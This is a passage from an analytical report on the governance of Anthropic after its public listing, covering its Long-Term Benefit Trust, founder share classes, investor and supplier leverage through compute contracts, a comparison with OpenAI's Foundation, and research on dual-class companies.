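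A split among the founders therefore lets the other shareholders decide, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private. It also means that an investor who wants a change only has to persuade enough founders to prevent a majority, rather than persuade a majority of them.

The Class F share ends once the number of the seven founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. With three founders left, the share would still exist, and two of them would be a majority that could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

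After Class F ends, holders of Class A shares will fill the three seats that the Trust does not control. KSL reported that the board will also divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. Craigslist used the same defence against eBay, although here the Trust's majority would already prevent a takeover of the board.

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point, and thinks it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design, described the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. The first five included Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on making AI systems do what people intend. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former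 chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. They may be harder to intimidate than a panel of AI researchers, but they will depend more on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust's trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and that the Trust would gain its board seats in stages. Because the arrangement was experimental, the company added what it called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power.

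Outsiders couldn't tell how strong this protection was, because Anthropic did not publish the percentages. The charter that loops read in October 2026 contained no such override. It allowed the Trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the Trust consented and several classes of shareholder approved. loops concluded that the override must be in the still-secret agreement governing the Trust.

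The listing appears to have changed who holds this power. After a close reading of the registration document, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. That fits with Class E, a share with no economic value that lets employees vote on a few protected matters, but it is one reader's conclusion about a long legal text. How easily the founders could use this power also depends on how many employees have to agree, since it would be far easier to win over half the staff than three-quarters.

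If Mowshowitz is right, the change is larger than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old override needed 85% of the votes and that founders and staff held 30%. Neither these insiders nor the investors could have removed the Trust without the other group's help. Under the new arrangement, the insiders can remove it alone, and outside investors cannot get around this through the general vote because they hold less than half of it.

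Giving investors few or no votes makes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust much safer from them but much more vulnerable to the founders. That vulnerability matters because a trust that elects most of the board can check the chief executive as well as the shareholders. For example, the four directors it chooses could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, for releasing a model too early. The founders could then ask the staff to join them in overruling the trustees.

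Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its attitude to safety, and they might refuse to help a founder who had plainly abandoned it. But they might also side with the founder, because they own shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars and know the founders far better than they know the trustees. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave (Fortune, 2026). They got him back without a formal vote on the matter, whereas Anthropic's staff would have a legal way to reach the same result.

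Anthropic has also planned for the Trust losing its share. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. Those provisions allow directors to put safety ahead of profit but rarely require it, so without the Trust the company's caution would depend on whoever elected the board.

### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI gives its charity more power over the board than Anthropic gives the Trust. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, and can replace them at any time. It does this through a special class of share called Class N. Anthropic uses the same name for a different share, which gives business partners no general vote.

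The Foundation also has direct power over releases, which Anthropic's trustees lack. Its safety and security committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

California and Delaware insisted on these powers before allowing the restructuring. They also required the directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. OpenAI agreed to notify the states' attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

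| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Trust chooses four of seven, and the founders decide the rest | The Foundation chooses all of them |
| Who chooses the trustees or the Foundation's directors | They choose their own successors | They choose their own successors |
| Who can halt a release | The company's board and managers | The company's board and managers, and the Foundation's safety committee |
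| What directors may consider on safety | Shareholders' money, the people affected and the public purpose | The mission only |
| Who can step in from outside | Certain large, long-term shareholders can sue to enforce the Trust's terms | The attorneys general can sue to enforce the charity's purpose and the 2025 agreement |

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is clearly stronger. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, a director who votes to release a risky model can say that the profits justified it. An OpenAI director can't use that defence, at least when the question is plainly about safety. Many decisions are less clear, such as how quickly to expand or how many staff to assign to testing, because they affect safety but also look like ordinary business.

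The arrangement's main weakness was that the two boards had almost the same members. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only director of the Foundation who did not also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, though he could attend its meetings as an observer. The other directors had to supervise themselves, and people who have just approved a launch for the company will find it difficult to condemn it on behalf of the charity.

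The attorneys general provide an outside check that has no real equivalent at Anthropic. They own no shares and cannot profit from a release. But they are elected politicians with many other responsibilities, and they would have to learn about a dangerous decision in time and understand it well enough to act. They are more likely to prevent another change to the structure than to stop the release of a particular model.

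### Too little or too much

Fried and Reiter use "guardians" to mean people who can put a company's mission ahead of its investors and whom those investors did not choose. In their 2026 paper, they argue that guardians are dangerous in two opposite ways.

Both dangers have the same cause. A for-profit company can measure its profit, pay managers for increasing it and dismiss them if they fail. Nobody can measure "the benefit of humanity" well enough to pay someone for achieving it. If investors also can't dismiss the guardians, the guardians become what Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals", who answer to no one.

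Most critics expect guardians in this position to do too little, by giving way to the founders, investors and staff who want growth. The Harvard law scholar Tallarita made this case shortly after Altman's return to OpenAI, predicting that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" (quoted in Fried and Reiter).

Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much. People who answer to no one can follow their own reading of the mission, however much it costs investors, and the reaction may leave the mission worse off. They call this "double trouble". Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in Israel, and Unilever responded by making those sales permanent. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, apparently in part over safety. He returned within days, nearly all the directors lost their seats, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left. Fried told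 Fortune that the Ben & Jerry's structure was "an ill-considered arrangement" that he had assumed nobody would copy.

An override that lets investors remove the guardians makes a dispute less likely to destroy the company, because investors will probably use it before that happens. But guardians who know this will hesitate to start a dispute, even when they are right. Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic's override might be why it had avoided a crisis, but they acknowledged that it also left the Trust less able to pursue its mission.

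The trade-off is probably worse for safety than it first appears, because people use an override only against expensive decisions. Nobody would organise a supermajority to reverse a two-week delay, but they might to reverse one that cost the company $100 billion. They would have the same reason to do it whether the trustees were being foolish or had correctly spotted a catastrophe. The override is therefore most likely to matter in the kind of case the Trust exists for.

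In May 2026, Fried and Reiter advised investors to be wary of guardians they can't remove. At the time, investors had a part in Anthropic's override. If founders and employees now control it, outside investors have lost most of the protection that Fried and Reiter thought they needed. Investors still bought about $93.5 billion of shares in the listing, including the extra shares that the underwriters sold. Perhaps they trusted the founders, who own a tenth of the company, to look after its value. They may also have wanted the shares enough not to care who controlled the override.

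### What three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians can override investors and the two groups' aims sharply conflict. They exclude companies such as Bosch and Patagonia, which have mission-minded owners but no outside investors. They also exclude Novo Nordisk and Hershey, because the foundation and the trust that control them want much the same things as the other shareholders.

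Of the three, only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both had a public crisis. Two cases are too few to show that such arrangements usually fail, because if each had an even chance of failing, both would fail a quarter of the time. Anthropic's lack of a public crisis is no stronger as evidence, because its Trust is three years old and Ben & Jerry's board lasted more than twenty years before its first public fight with Unilever.

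The three sets of guardians also had very different powers. Ben & Jerry's directors could veto certain actions at a subsidiary, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and settled the budget. OpenAI's board ran the whole organisation and could dismiss its leader. Anthropic's trustees choose directors and then mostly have to leave decisions to them. A failure in one of these arrangements is therefore weak evidence about the others. The issues differ too, since Ben & Jerry's position on Israel has little in common with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

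OpenAI's crisis fits the theory less well than Ben & Jerry's does. The board said at the time that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review later put the dismissal down to a breakdown in trust. The reviewers concluded that concern about product safety was not the reason. OpenAI's new board had commissioned the review and had an obvious interest in that answer, so the review doesn't settle the matter. But if the directors mainly thought Altman was misleading them, they were doing what any board should do, and the episode is weak evidence about guardians who take a mission too far.

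Altman's dismissal may even be better evidence for Tallarita's view. The directors had complete legal authority to dismiss him, but their decision lasted less than a week because the staff, Microsoft and the other investors wanted him back. Fried and Reiter would say that the board went too far and provoked a backlash. Tallarita could answer that the board gave way because the company needed money and staff. Both explanations fit the facts, but they imply opposite remedies. A lab whose guardians go too far should make them easier to remove, while one whose guardians give way too easily should make them harder to remove or give them money and staff of their own.

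Fried and Reiter also make an argument that doesn't depend on these cases. They doubt that guardians at one or two labs would do society much good, because less careful rivals would take the business that the careful labs refused. This is partly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, which makes the chance of at least one disaster about 9.6%. If guardians at one lab reduced its risk to zero, the total would fall to about 7.8%. That reduction would be well worth having, but it would disappear if the other four labs took on the refused customers and each raised its own risk to 2.5%.

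### The case for a failsafe

Anthropic's designers had a reasonable case for allowing the Trust to be overridden. Nobody had tried such a structure at an AI lab before. The trustees might be incompetent, fall out with one another, or read the mission in a way that nobody else could accept, and without an override the company would be permanently unable to fix the problem. Requiring a larger supermajority as the Trust gained power also made sense, because the designers expected to learn from experience and to have less need for changes later, when mistakes would matter more.

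The Ben & Jerry's case supports part of this argument. The company's agreement gave its parent company no lawful way to remove the independent directors without their consent, but this did not protect them. After years of fighting, the parent company changed the rules on who could serve. A published override with a high threshold might have led to a more honest contest, and perhaps a compromise.

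The designers' argument justifies an override only if the right people hold it. A supermajority of all shareholders would have included founders, employees and investors, who disagree about many things and would seldom unite against the Trust unless it had done something seriously wrong. Founders and employees are a narrower group who work together every day, depend on the same share price, and include the managers whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check. If Anthropic wanted to protect the Trust from investors, it could have required the founders' and employees' consent as well as a supermajority of the other shareholders. That would have made the Trust harder for any group to remove, but also harder to fix.

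Stokel-Walker asks who at Anthropic "actually gets to say no" when safety and profit conflict. For now it is mainly the founders. They decide the general vote, two of them sit on the board, and they can probably overrule the trustees if the staff agree. Investors can't vote to make the founders release a model early or to stop them from doing so.

Whether this makes Anthropic safer depends on what those seven people want, and the evidence is mixed. They have pledged most of their wealth to charity, and in 2022 Amodei gave up a commercial lead to avoid starting a race. Mowshowitz thought their registration document played down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has good reasons to sound normal, so the document may show more about how Anthropic wanted to appear to investors than about what the founders would do.

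The founders will also leave eventually, and their influence will pass to trustees chosen by earlier trustees, possibly after several rounds of succession. Ben & Jerry's directors picked their successors in the same way, and by the time of the dispute over Israel, the board and its critics disagreed completely about what the founders' mission had been.

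## What power do investors keep without votes?

Amazon owns about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, yet neither can vote on general company matters. Both supply computing power that Anthropic relies on, and both have promised it money that it hasn't yet received. Their shares come with some legal rights, but their contracts probably give them more influence.

### Class votes and lawsuits

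Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where even non-voting shareholders get a vote on charter changes that harm their class of shares in particular. For example, Anthropic couldn't reduce the profits due to its non-voting Class N shares unless the holders of most of them agreed. Amazon and Google appear to own most of that class, so together they could probably block such a change.

This right is narrow. The social media company Snap sold non-voting shares to the public in 2017 and later amended its charter to protect its officers from some lawsuits. Holders of the non-voting shares argued that they had lost a right to sue and should have had a vote on the change. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2024 because the right to sue belonged to shareholders in general, not to their class in particular. Decisions to delay a model or weaken a safety policy don't alter anyone's shares,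 so they wouldn't give Class N holders a vote either.

Shareholders don't need votes to sue directors. In a public benefit corporation the size of Anthropic, anyone with listed shares worth $2 million can claim that the directors failed to balance profit against the company's purpose. At the listing price, that is about 24,100 shares. But the case would be hard to win, because Delaware law accepts the directors' decision if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest and made a choice that someone of sound judgment would approve. A carefully considered decision to delay a release would pass that test, as would most carefully considered decisions to go ahead with one.

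Investors have a better chance if a company misled them. US securities law lets them sue when false statements caused them to overpay for their shares. A listed lab that described a safety test it had never run could face such a case if its share price fell when the truth came out. Non-voting shareholders can therefore punish some broken promises, but the risk of a lawsuit also gives a lab's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

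### Selling the shares

Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the listing price, far more than all the shares in the public offering. Selling them quickly would almost certainly push the price down and cost Amazon money too, so its threat to sell is weaker than the size of its stake suggests. A smaller holder can sell before the price moves much, but its leaving also matters less.

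Withholding votes from a supplier protects Anthropic only while the supplier keeps its shares, because Anthropic's terms generally turn Class N shares into voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. If Amazon sold its whole stake to such buyers, they would hold close to a fifth of the Class A votes but only about 9% of the general vote, so the founders could still outvote them. The buyers' votes would matter much more if the founders were deadlocked, or after the founders' special share had ended.

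### Suppliers who own shares

Seven technology companies bought Class N shares in the $26 billion private sale. Zinner notes that five of them already sold chips or computing to Anthropic, directly or through partners. The other two, Micron and TSMC Partners, belong to groups that make memory and chips for the whole industry.

The table shows the money flowing each way between Anthropic and five of its suppliers. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes the figures for the purchases and for the payments to Microsoft and Broadcom from the final prospectus. The minimums for Google and Amazon come from an amended filing described in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

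| Supplier | Paid in the private sale | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | What the supplier may still provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | At least $121.3 billion for computing | Up to $10 billion, subject to revenue targets and other conditions |
| Amazon | – | At least $110.0 billion for computing | Up to $15 billion, as computing capacity reaches milestones |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | At least $47.2 billion for computing | – |
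| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | About $125.2 billion in equipment rent over five years | Up to $42 billion in loans, for rent only |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | – | Up to $2.5 billion, as delivery and use of its chips reach milestones |

Contracts limit how much of Anthropic the two largest holders can own, but the limits don't protect Anthropic much. Fortune (2026) described Google's as a hard cap of 15%. The exact figure is 14.99%, and Google can waive it, as Zinner (2026) found in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Amazon can likewise waive its own limit of 12%. (Amazon's 14.6% stake exceeds 12%, so the limit presumably uses a broader count of shares.)

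Amazon has chosen not to waive the limit, so it remains a lender as well as a shareholder. It holds old loans to Anthropic with $6.2 billion of principal, which convert into stock at about $3.37 a share. The limit kept most of them from converting at the listing. The shares Amazon could still receive for those loans were worth about $128 billion at the listing price. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon would own 23.6% of the company if every loan converted.

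Amazon therefore gains more from Anthropic's growth than its current stake suggests, and would lose more if a disaster ruined the company. Its loans also give it a practical advantage over other creditors. If a loan matures without converting into shares, Amazon can collect what it is owed by paying Anthropic less under some of their other contracts.

### Bills that fall due during a pause

Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it to computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus.

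The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require minimum payments "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach, although it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers. It could not end the contracts because of a safety pause. If the year's payments are spread evenly, about $17.7 billion would come due during a three-month pause, more than the $16.3 billion Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026.

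Anthropic would still earn money from its existing models during a pause, so it wouldn't have to find the whole sum elsewhere. But using fewer chips would save it very little. As in the metal mines, stopping would be expensive, whatever the suppliers wanted. Even if Google sincerely supported a pause, Anthropic would still owe it the same amount.

One large agreement is more flexible. Anthropic has arranged to spend up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, but from early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could use that clause to cut its costs during a long pause, and SpaceXAI could use it to take capacity away from a competitor.

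Broadcom's loans could help Anthropic through a pause by covering its chip rent and leaving its cash for other things, but they are expensive. Rijo reports that they carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and that Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. Over five years, a $1 billion loan would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%. A lab that borrowed to get through a pause would come out with more debt and a stronger reason to release its next model quickly.

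### Money in instalments

Staged financing gave SoftBank leverage over OpenAI's cap on returns. How much leverage an investor gets this way depends on the lab's other funding options. Suppose a hypothetical lab needs $10 billion and its investor will pay only if the lab drops a safety test. If someone else would provide the money on terms that cost the lab $500 million more, the lab should refuse to drop the test if it values the test at more than $500 million. If nobody else will invest and the lab is about to run out of cash, refusing could put it out of business.

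Google's remaining $10 billion is subject to conditions, including targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses those targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded them in the past, but the figures are blacked out in the filed contract. If the target were, hypothetically, $80 billion and Anthropic expected $82 billion in revenue, a safety delay that cost $1 billion in sales would have no further effect, but one that cost $3 billion would also put the $10 billion at risk. Companies straining to meet analysts' forecasts had a similar incentive to avoid falling just short.

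The conditions on the other instalments also reward growth. Amazon's money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, and AMD's becomes available as Anthropic receives and uses more AMD chips. None of the published conditions rewards caution, though an investor could tie an instalment to an outside safety review just as easily as to a revenue target.

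The listing reduced this pressure. Google's $10 billion purchase came out of a further $20 billion it had offered conditionally, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards its commitment of up to $5 billion. Anthropic therefore received $12.5 billion without first having to meet the original conditions.

The seven buyers in the private sale would pay only if the listing went ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Anthropic could have completed the listing without them, but if a safety problem had led it to postpone the listing, it would also have had to wait for the $26 billion.

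An investor with a large stake also has to consider how withholding money would affect the value of its own shares. Google's stake was worth about $147 billion at the listing price, so a 7% fall would cost it about $10 billion. Google would be foolish to respond to a short delay by withholding cash that Anthropic needed, but it might be willing to defer a payment that Anthropic could manage without.

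### What regulators found in the agreements

Competition authorities have read unpublished investment agreements. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic, which could convert only into non-voting shares. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes Amazon's right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and to raise concerns with them. The CMA redacted the list of issues and some other rights. Tech Monitor reported that Anthropic also had to tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer.

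Amazon can use a right to consult to argue against a delay before it happens, but not to stop the decision. The managers it would be arguing with need its chips and may want its next $5 billion, so they know what is at stake even if Amazon makes no threat.

The CMA said that an agreement to supply computing might make a developer so dependent that the supplier could materially influence its commercial policy, and that rights to consult and advise could contribute to such influence. It reached no conclusion about Amazon because Anthropic's British revenue was below the £70 million that would have given the CMA jurisdiction, and the two companies' combined share of supply was also too small.

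Google had similar rights under a side letter first signed with Anthropic in October 2022. The CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. This time it did reach a view, saying the evidence did not indicate that Google could exercise material influence over Anthropic, according to Verdict. That is the best evidence that a large non-voting investor need not have much power over a lab, but it is two years old. Google has since agreed to supply at least $121 billion of computing and has attached revenue targets to its funding.

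In the United States, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff studied both of these partnerships and Microsoft's with OpenAI. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes at least one agreement that gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and some that gave it exclusive or preferential treatment. The CMA described Amazon's and Google's supply and distribution agreements with Anthropic as non-exclusive, so the exclusive terms may have come mainly from Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. The FTC staff disguised many details to protect trade secrets, so it is hard to match each right to a company.

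The labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. The cloud companies could also obtain confidential information about the labs' finances, customers and methods of developing models, and some agreements may have let the partners place engineers in each other's companies. The staff warned that contracts and technical barriers could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers.

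This information could matter for safety. A supplier that knows how much computing a lab plans to use, and when, may learn of a delay before other shareholders do. It might also notice carelessness at the lab, much as the large investors in coal companies seem to have restrained managers by watching them. But Amazon and Google sell their own AI models, so they could also use what they learn to compete with the lab.

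No supplier is known to have used any of these rights to press Anthropic to change its safety commitments. Zinner notes that the rights in the 2026 contracts do not show that a supplier has used them. The FTC's staff found that some companies had used their rights more than others. Private conversations between a lab and its suppliers would rarely become public, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that suppliers have stayed out of safety decisions.

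### How much does Anthropic depend on its suppliers?

Anthropic may be able to resist considerable pressure from investors. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and private sale, and it already had about $131 billion. Together, these sums would cover more than three years of payments at the current year's rate, even if it earned nothing. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. If so, Anthropic could probably replace an investor who made unreasonable demands.

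Anthropic's business also looks healthier than its first-half net loss of $80.7 billion suggests. Much of that loss probably comes from Amazon's convertible loans. Anthropic has to record a loss when they become more valuable, even though this uses no cash. Its computing and infrastructure costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later.

Competition among suppliers also limits investors' power. Anthropic says it manages chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as "a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If Google made a demand Anthropic disliked, Anthropic could move some of its work to Amazon's chips. Google would also be in a dispute with a customer that had promised it more than $121 billion.

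Anthropic could move its work off Google's computers, but it would still owe Google the minimum payment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and Anthropic pays cloud companies fees on nearly half of its sales. It might find those customers harder to replace than the chips.

Even with the proceeds of the listing, Anthropic's cash covers little more than a quarter of the $900 billion in commitments, and the company will have to earn or raise the rest. It could probably afford a pause of a few months. A two-year pause would use up much of the cash and might cause the company to miss its revenue targets just as it needed new investors.

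Competition between suppliers protects Anthropic best against a demand that only one of them would make, such as a request to stop using a rival's chips. It offers less protection against pressure to avoid a long pause, which would hurt all of them because each expects to make money from Anthropic's growth.

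## What is the record of companies with unequal voting shares?

Anthropic's public listing is too recent to show how its founders will use votes that investors can't outweigh. But other companies have sold shares with few or no votes for more than a century. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a survey of the research, dates the first American non-voting common shares to 1898, when the International Silver Company authorised them. Other companies followed, and by 1926 the New York Stock Exchange was refusing to list such shares. Since 1994 the American exchanges have let companies list with unequal votes but barred them from later taking votes away from existing shareholders. Economists call these companies dual-class, even when they have more than two classes of share.

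### How common they are, and what buyers earned

*Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) counts 90 companies that listed in the United States in 2025, of which 37 (41%) had unequal voting shares. Among the technology companies, 15 of 31 had them. In 1980, one company out of 71 did.

Ritter also calculated the three-year returns for investors who bought at the end of the first day's trading. The last column compares each group's returns with those of older listed companies of similar size and valuation.

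| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, unequal votes | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, equal votes | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, unequal votes | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, equal votes | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Buyers of dual-class technology companies did very well, though a few enormous successes can lift the average. Outside technology, unequal votes made little difference to returns. The returns also don't show whether founder control made the companies better, because investors who expect founders to misuse their power pay less for the shares at the start and can still earn a normal return afterwards.

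### The gap between votes and money

If a bad decision costs a company $100 million, a founder who owns 40% of it loses $40 million, while one who owns 2% loses only $2 million. The founder with 2% can still make that decision if they hold a majority of the votes. Economists therefore expect more waste at companies where insiders (directors and officers) hold a much larger share of the votes than of the equity.

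Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, built the first full list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the claim on profits. Companies were worth more where insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less where they had more of the votes. When Gompers and colleagues tried to correct for the kinds of company that choose unequal votes, the effect of votes almost disappeared, while the effect of profit claims mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt that the correction worked. It relied partly on whether a company was named after a person, which may affect its value in other ways because a founder or family often runs such companies.

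Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list to study how companies used their money. They divided insiders' percentage of the votes by their percentage of the profits. When this ratio was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much companies typically differ), an extra dollar of company cash was worth about 8 cents less to outside shareholders. Chief executives earned about $1.05 million more a year, compared with average pay of $3.5 million. When the company announced a takeover, its shares did about one percentage point worse over five days.

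They estimated that, among the quarter of takeovers with the worst stock market reactions, companies with the lowest ratios had a 9.3% chance of withdrawing, against 0.6% for those with the highest. The sample included only 24 withdrawn deals, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, managers seem to have paid less attention to shareholders who had less power over them.

A lab that wants to delay a model needs managers who can ignore a negative stock market reaction in the same way. A safety delay that costs the company $100 million costs the founder with a 2% stake only $2 million, so the founder has less financial reason to avoid it. In these studies, that delay would count as a loss to shareholders, along with the bad takeovers and the extra pay. The studies show that protected insiders are freer to spend shareholders' money, but they can't show whether they would spend it on safety.

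### An advantage that fades

Early research compared dual-class companies of all ages with other companies, which hid how their relative value changed as they aged. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with equal-vote companies of similar size, industry, profitability and listing date. It measured value by Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets. At the end of the listing year, Tobin's q averaged 3.20 for dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of 14%. The premium disappeared within about five years, and dual-class companies were valued at a discount after seven to nine years.

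Only companies run by founders aged 49 or younger had a clear early premium. The later fall was sharpest where the gap between insiders' voting power and their financial stake had widened, usually because they had sold shares but kept control. This fits the idea that a founder's vision is most valuable early and that self-interest does more damage later.

Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long*, studied 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. They similarly found that young ones were worth about 9% more than comparable equal-vote companies but lost that advantage as they aged. Their profit margins, productivity and pace of innovation also declined relative to other companies.

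Kim and Michaely have since replaced that paper with *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026), which follows companies that changed their voting rules after listing and compares them with companies that did not. In the year a company adopted unequal votes, its Tobin's q rose by 0.21 relative to the others. That gain had almost disappeared ten years later, as in the earlier work. But other inventors cited the company's patents more often, and the increase lasted, which contradicts the earlier finding that innovation fades.

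Their model explains how both could happen. A founder first puts in effort *x*, which determines how productive the company will be. Shareholders with votes might dismiss the founder once the hard work is done, and a founder who foresees this will work less. Permanent control removes the fear of dismissal, but it also lets the founder divert a growing fraction of the company's cash to private ends. After *t* years that fraction is

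*b*<sub>t</sub> = *φ*(1 − *e*<sup>−*τt*</sup>),

which starts at zero and rises towards a ceiling *φ* at a speed set by *τ*. Each year's dividends are higher under founder control as long as

*x*<sub>dual</sub>(1 − *b*<sub>t</sub>) > *x*<sub>single</sub>.

In an invented example where control makes the founder's effort 15% more productive, the ceiling is 30% and *τ* is 0.1, the advantage lasts about 5.7 years. The share price would fall behind sooner, because buyers look ahead.

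### Strong founders get strong terms

Founders of the most promising companies can demand the most favourable terms, so dual-class companies may start out more valuable for reasons unrelated to their voting rules. Their premium could then shrink because early enthusiasm usually fades. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results also fit this explanation.

There is good evidence that founders keep more control when they have more bargaining power. Adams and Ferreira describe research by Aggarwal and colleagues on nearly 6,000 listings, in which the share of founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019. Founders kept more control when private investors had more money to offer, because the founders could then delay listing. Software companies also became more likely to list under founder control after cloud computing reduced the capital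 they needed.

The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Cremers and colleagues found that dual-class companies were worth less than equal-vote companies in an unmatched comparison, but worth more at listing when compared with similar equal-vote companies. Kim and colleagues followed companies that switched structure, which removes the effect of fixed differences between companies. However, companies choose when to switch, and may do so because their prospects have improved.

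Legal bans are a better test because companies don't choose them. In 1930, dual-class companies made up half the value of Belgium's stock exchange. When Belgium abolished unequal votes in 1934, share prices rose at companies that had adopted them some time after their founding and dipped slightly at those that had always had them, according to a study that Adams and Ferreira review. *Dual Class Shares and Firm Valuation* (Lel, Netter and colleagues, 2025) used more recent data and found that bans led to less research, lower value and lower profitability in the long run. Neither result supports the view that unequal votes are harmful everywhere.

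### Should founder control expire?

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, accept that founder control may be worth having when a company goes public, but object to making it permanent. They argue that the founder's special insight becomes less useful as the company matures and the world changes, while the temptation to misuse control grows as the founder sells shares. They propose that control expire after a fixed period unless shareholders with no tie to the founder vote to extend it.

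Founders are unlikely to give up control without such a rule. If equal votes would make a company worth $10 billion more, a founder with a 5% stake would gain $500 million but lose the benefits of control, including the job. Only about a fifth of the dual-class companies in the Cremers study gave their shares equal votes within ten years of listing.

The usual defence of unequal voting shares is that some projects take longer than investors will wait. Studies of patents give this reasonable support. Cao, Leng and colleagues examined 362 dual-class companies and found significant effects on innovation in high-tech sectors and in industries where innovation is hard (*The innovation effect of dual-class shares*, 2020). Baran, Forst and Via found more and better patents where insiders had more control than their money alone would give them, but only at companies short of funds. They first estimated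 that the benefit lasted about five years (*How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), and later that it lasted up to ten (*Dual-class share structure and innovation*, 2023).

Kim and colleagues add that founders have less reason to put in early effort if they know their control will end. This is a considerable change from 2019, when Kim and Michaely recommended expiry dates. The new argument rests partly on the assumption that patents measure a founder's personal effort, which is doubtful in a company with thousands of engineers.

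If an AI lab's models became more dangerous as it matured, an expiry date on its unequal voting rights would be badly timed, because shareholders would regain power just as caution became more expensive. But the patent studies give little reassurance about leaving founders in control, because they suggest that secure founders pursue ambitious research, which may be the source of the danger at an AI lab.

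Founder control may also protect a chief executive less than its critics assume. Aran and colleagues, as described by Adams and Ferreira, compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with similar equal-vote companies. The chance that the chief executive would be replaced in a given year, other than through a sale of the company, was 7.0% at the dual-class companies and 7.6% at the equal-vote ones. The groups differed much more in takeovers, with 16% of the dual-class companies taken over, compared with 32% of the others. In their own, larger sample, Adams and Ferreira did not find that chief executives stayed longer at dual-class companies.

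### Social and environmental promises

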